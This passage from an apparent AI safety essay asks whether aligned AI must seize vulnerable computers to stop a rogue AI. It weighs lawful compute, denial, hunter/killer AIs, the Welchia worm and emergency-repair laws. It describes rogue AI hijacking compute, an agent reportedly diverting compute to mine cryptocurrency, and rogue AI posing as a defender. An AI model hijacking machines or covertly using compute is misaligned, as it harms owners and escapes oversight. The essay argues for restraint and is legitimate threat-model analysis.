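The reply's first premise assumes that aligned AI runs on the lawful side's chips. Taylor also calls the theorem good news provided that a large majority of powerful AI systems are aligned. There is already evidence of AI misusing compute from the inside. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

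If the models at several leading laboratories were misaligned, most of the advantage could disappear. But letting aligned AI break into other people's computers would make this problem worse, because a laboratory that wrongly believed its model was aligned would be giving a misaligned AI permission to spread.

Developers already limit what their models may do in case the models' judgement is wrong. Anthropic's description of the character it wants for its Claude models includes "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic explains that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. A rule against entering other people's machines would have the same advantages and drawback.

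### Taking a resource and denying it

A rogue AI has to use a vulnerable computer to benefit from it, while aligned AI benefits as long as the rogue AI cannot use it. Aligned AI does not need the computer for itself, because adding all 21,500 H100e to lawful holdings would increase them by only 0.13%. The owner can often keep the rogue AI out by installing an update, cancelling a key or turning off the power.

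Denial also changes the ratio far more than buying chips does. If a rogue AI holds 21,500 H100e and lawful owners hold 16 million, removing one H100e from the rogue AI changes the ratio as much as adding about 740 to lawful holdings. Halving the rogue AI's total would have the same effect as doubling the world's lawful compute. Denial can also push the rogue AI below a threshold, which a larger lawful total cannot do.

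Christiano makes a related point about the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a large majority need not copy a minority's strategy because it can simply stop the minority. *Environments for killing AIs* described a similar arrangement in 2013, in which AIs with a mutual agreement would join forces against one that broke it, for instance by depriving it of resources. According to the post, a major obstacle was the millions of poorly protected machines that someone could take over without their users noticing.

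Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers two kinds of AI tool for use after a rogue AI has spread around the world. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Owners would lose their computers' processing power to the vermin just as they would to the rogue AI, whereas a successful hunter/killer AI would give it back.

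Vermeer calls both ideas highly speculative and doubts that a hunter could be effective while staying under human control. But he also thinks the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for compute on many different devices and fight their defences. This advantage supports the reply from lawful holdings, and if ability depends closely on compute, it might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control.

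Destroying computers indiscriminately would waste the lawful side's advantage in compute. Vermeer also examines nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulses can destroy electronics. By his rough calculation, strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and the damage to computers inside buildings is very uncertain. If the pulses destroyed the same proportion of lawful and hijacked machines, people would lose about 740 H100e for each one the rogue AI lost. They would also lose power and communications that they might need to fight it.

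### What defenders can close with permission

Whether restraint matters in practice depends on how much hijacked compute lies beyond the reach of lawful denial.

| Opening | Who can close it lawfully | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and cloud accounts | The provider, by cancelling access or limiting spending | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Compromised clusters | The owner or operator, by isolating machines or cutting power | Careless owners, hidden operations and uncooperative countries |
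| Home computers that still get updates | The software's maker, if the owner has accepted automatic repairs | Owners who refuse or delay updates |
| Home computers that criminals have infected | Police with a court order | Machines outside the court's jurisdiction |
| Neglected computers that nobody has attacked yet | The owner | Nearly all of them, if the owner does not act |

Neglected home computers are the hardest machines to lawfully keep from a rogue AI, but they would supply little of its compute. In the middle estimates, all home computers together supply 0.14% of the compute that a rogue AI could use to run a large model, and about 2% for a small one. Nearly all the rest would come from cloud accounts and clusters, where a company can usually cut off access to its own machines without going to court.

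Careless owners, like those of the Ray clusters, are a small exception. An uncooperative country could matter much more. A site with 130,000 H100e, about the size of Alibaba's at Zhangbei in January 2026, would have six times the middle estimate for all hijacked compute. If a rogue AI controlled such a site and neither the owner nor the local authorities would intervene, other countries could block the site's connections to their networks but could not lawfully enter it.

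Permission also depends on who is acting. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that perhaps only an official police AI could act against another AI without the owner's approval, and only if the other AI was breaking the law. Governments have more legal freedom than companies, so a laboratory might hand a defensive AI over to a government. The post warns that the AI would then need to be reliably aligned with the country's political leaders. It could also act only within that country's jurisdiction.

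### Whether aligned AI should take vulnerable machines first

The case for seizing machines starts from the assumption that somebody will take them anyway. If the owner has ignored every warning and a rogue AI is about to break in, a careful intruder that fixes the security flaw does the owner less harm than a hostile one. Firefighters may break into a house to stop a fire from spreading, and few owners object afterwards. Waiting for permission could also take longer than the attack.

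This case is strongest if the aim is to stop the rogue AI from surviving, because lawful owners' greater compute cannot do that. But seizing machines would work only if almost none were missed. If aligned AI secured 99% of a million vulnerable home computers, 10,000 would remain. By the earlier assumptions, 500 of those would have usable graphics chips, and about 50 of the 500 could each run a capable small model alone, so the rogue AI would still have somewhere to run. It might also have a server elsewhere.

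Well-meant intrusions can also do damage. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers, removed a harmful program called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. As it spread, it produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks. A capable AI would presumably be more careful, but it would be changing millions of unfamiliar machines, some of which might run factories or medical equipment.

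Other countries might not believe the intruder was friendly. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that many people, institutions and countries could see even an aligned AI as a threat, because it would change the world in ways they had not agreed to. Breaking into their computers would give them a more concrete reason to see it as a threat. If several countries sent out defensive AIs, they might also fight each other for the same machines.

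The public at home might react badly too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a more powerful AI would face a stronger backlash for acting outside the law. In an extreme case, the AI might have to take over the world before it could break even minor laws. Christiano wanted to avoid that outcome when he argued against pivotal acts.

Restraint also has a practical benefit, because if aligned AI never enters a machine without permission, an owner who finds an uninvited AI there knows that something is wrong. If friendly intrusions were common, owners and police would have to work out the intention behind each one, and a rogue AI could pretend to be a defender.

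These points weigh heavily against letting AI developers or their models decide to seize machines, because little compute is at stake and the risks are large and hard to reverse. A law allowing public authorities to make emergency repairs is easier to defend, since a repair fixes the flaw without occupying the machine. The law could require a court's approval, public notice within days and compensation for damage. Current clean-up orders cover machines that criminals have already infected, so the main change would be to add machines under immediate threat.

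A government could misuse the power that a law like this would give it to enter private computers. The law would also need agreements with other countries to work abroad, and these take a long time to negotiate. Vermeer argues that planning and coordination before a crisis could create options that no country could arrange during one.

### Which version of the objection survives

The evidence is against one version of the pre-emption objection, that aligned AI will fall behind because it is not allowed to seize the machines a rogue AI would. Lawful owners would need to use just 0.13% of their compute against a rogue AI to have more working against it than it has itself, and the machines they are not allowed to enter supply very little useful compute. This conclusion depends on most of the AI running on lawful compute being aligned, and on owners noticing the rogue AI before it has taken a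 large data centre or grown by other means.

Another version of the objection is that law, ethics and distrust will leave open some opportunities that require little compute, and that one of these may be enough for a rogue AI to survive or cause a catastrophe. Lawful holdings do not answer this version, because more data centres would not give anyone permission to repair a stranger's computer, enter a site in an uncooperative country or release nanobots into the biosphere. How serious the problem is depends mainly on the minimum compute a rogue AI would need to cause a catastrophe, which nobody has reliably estimated.
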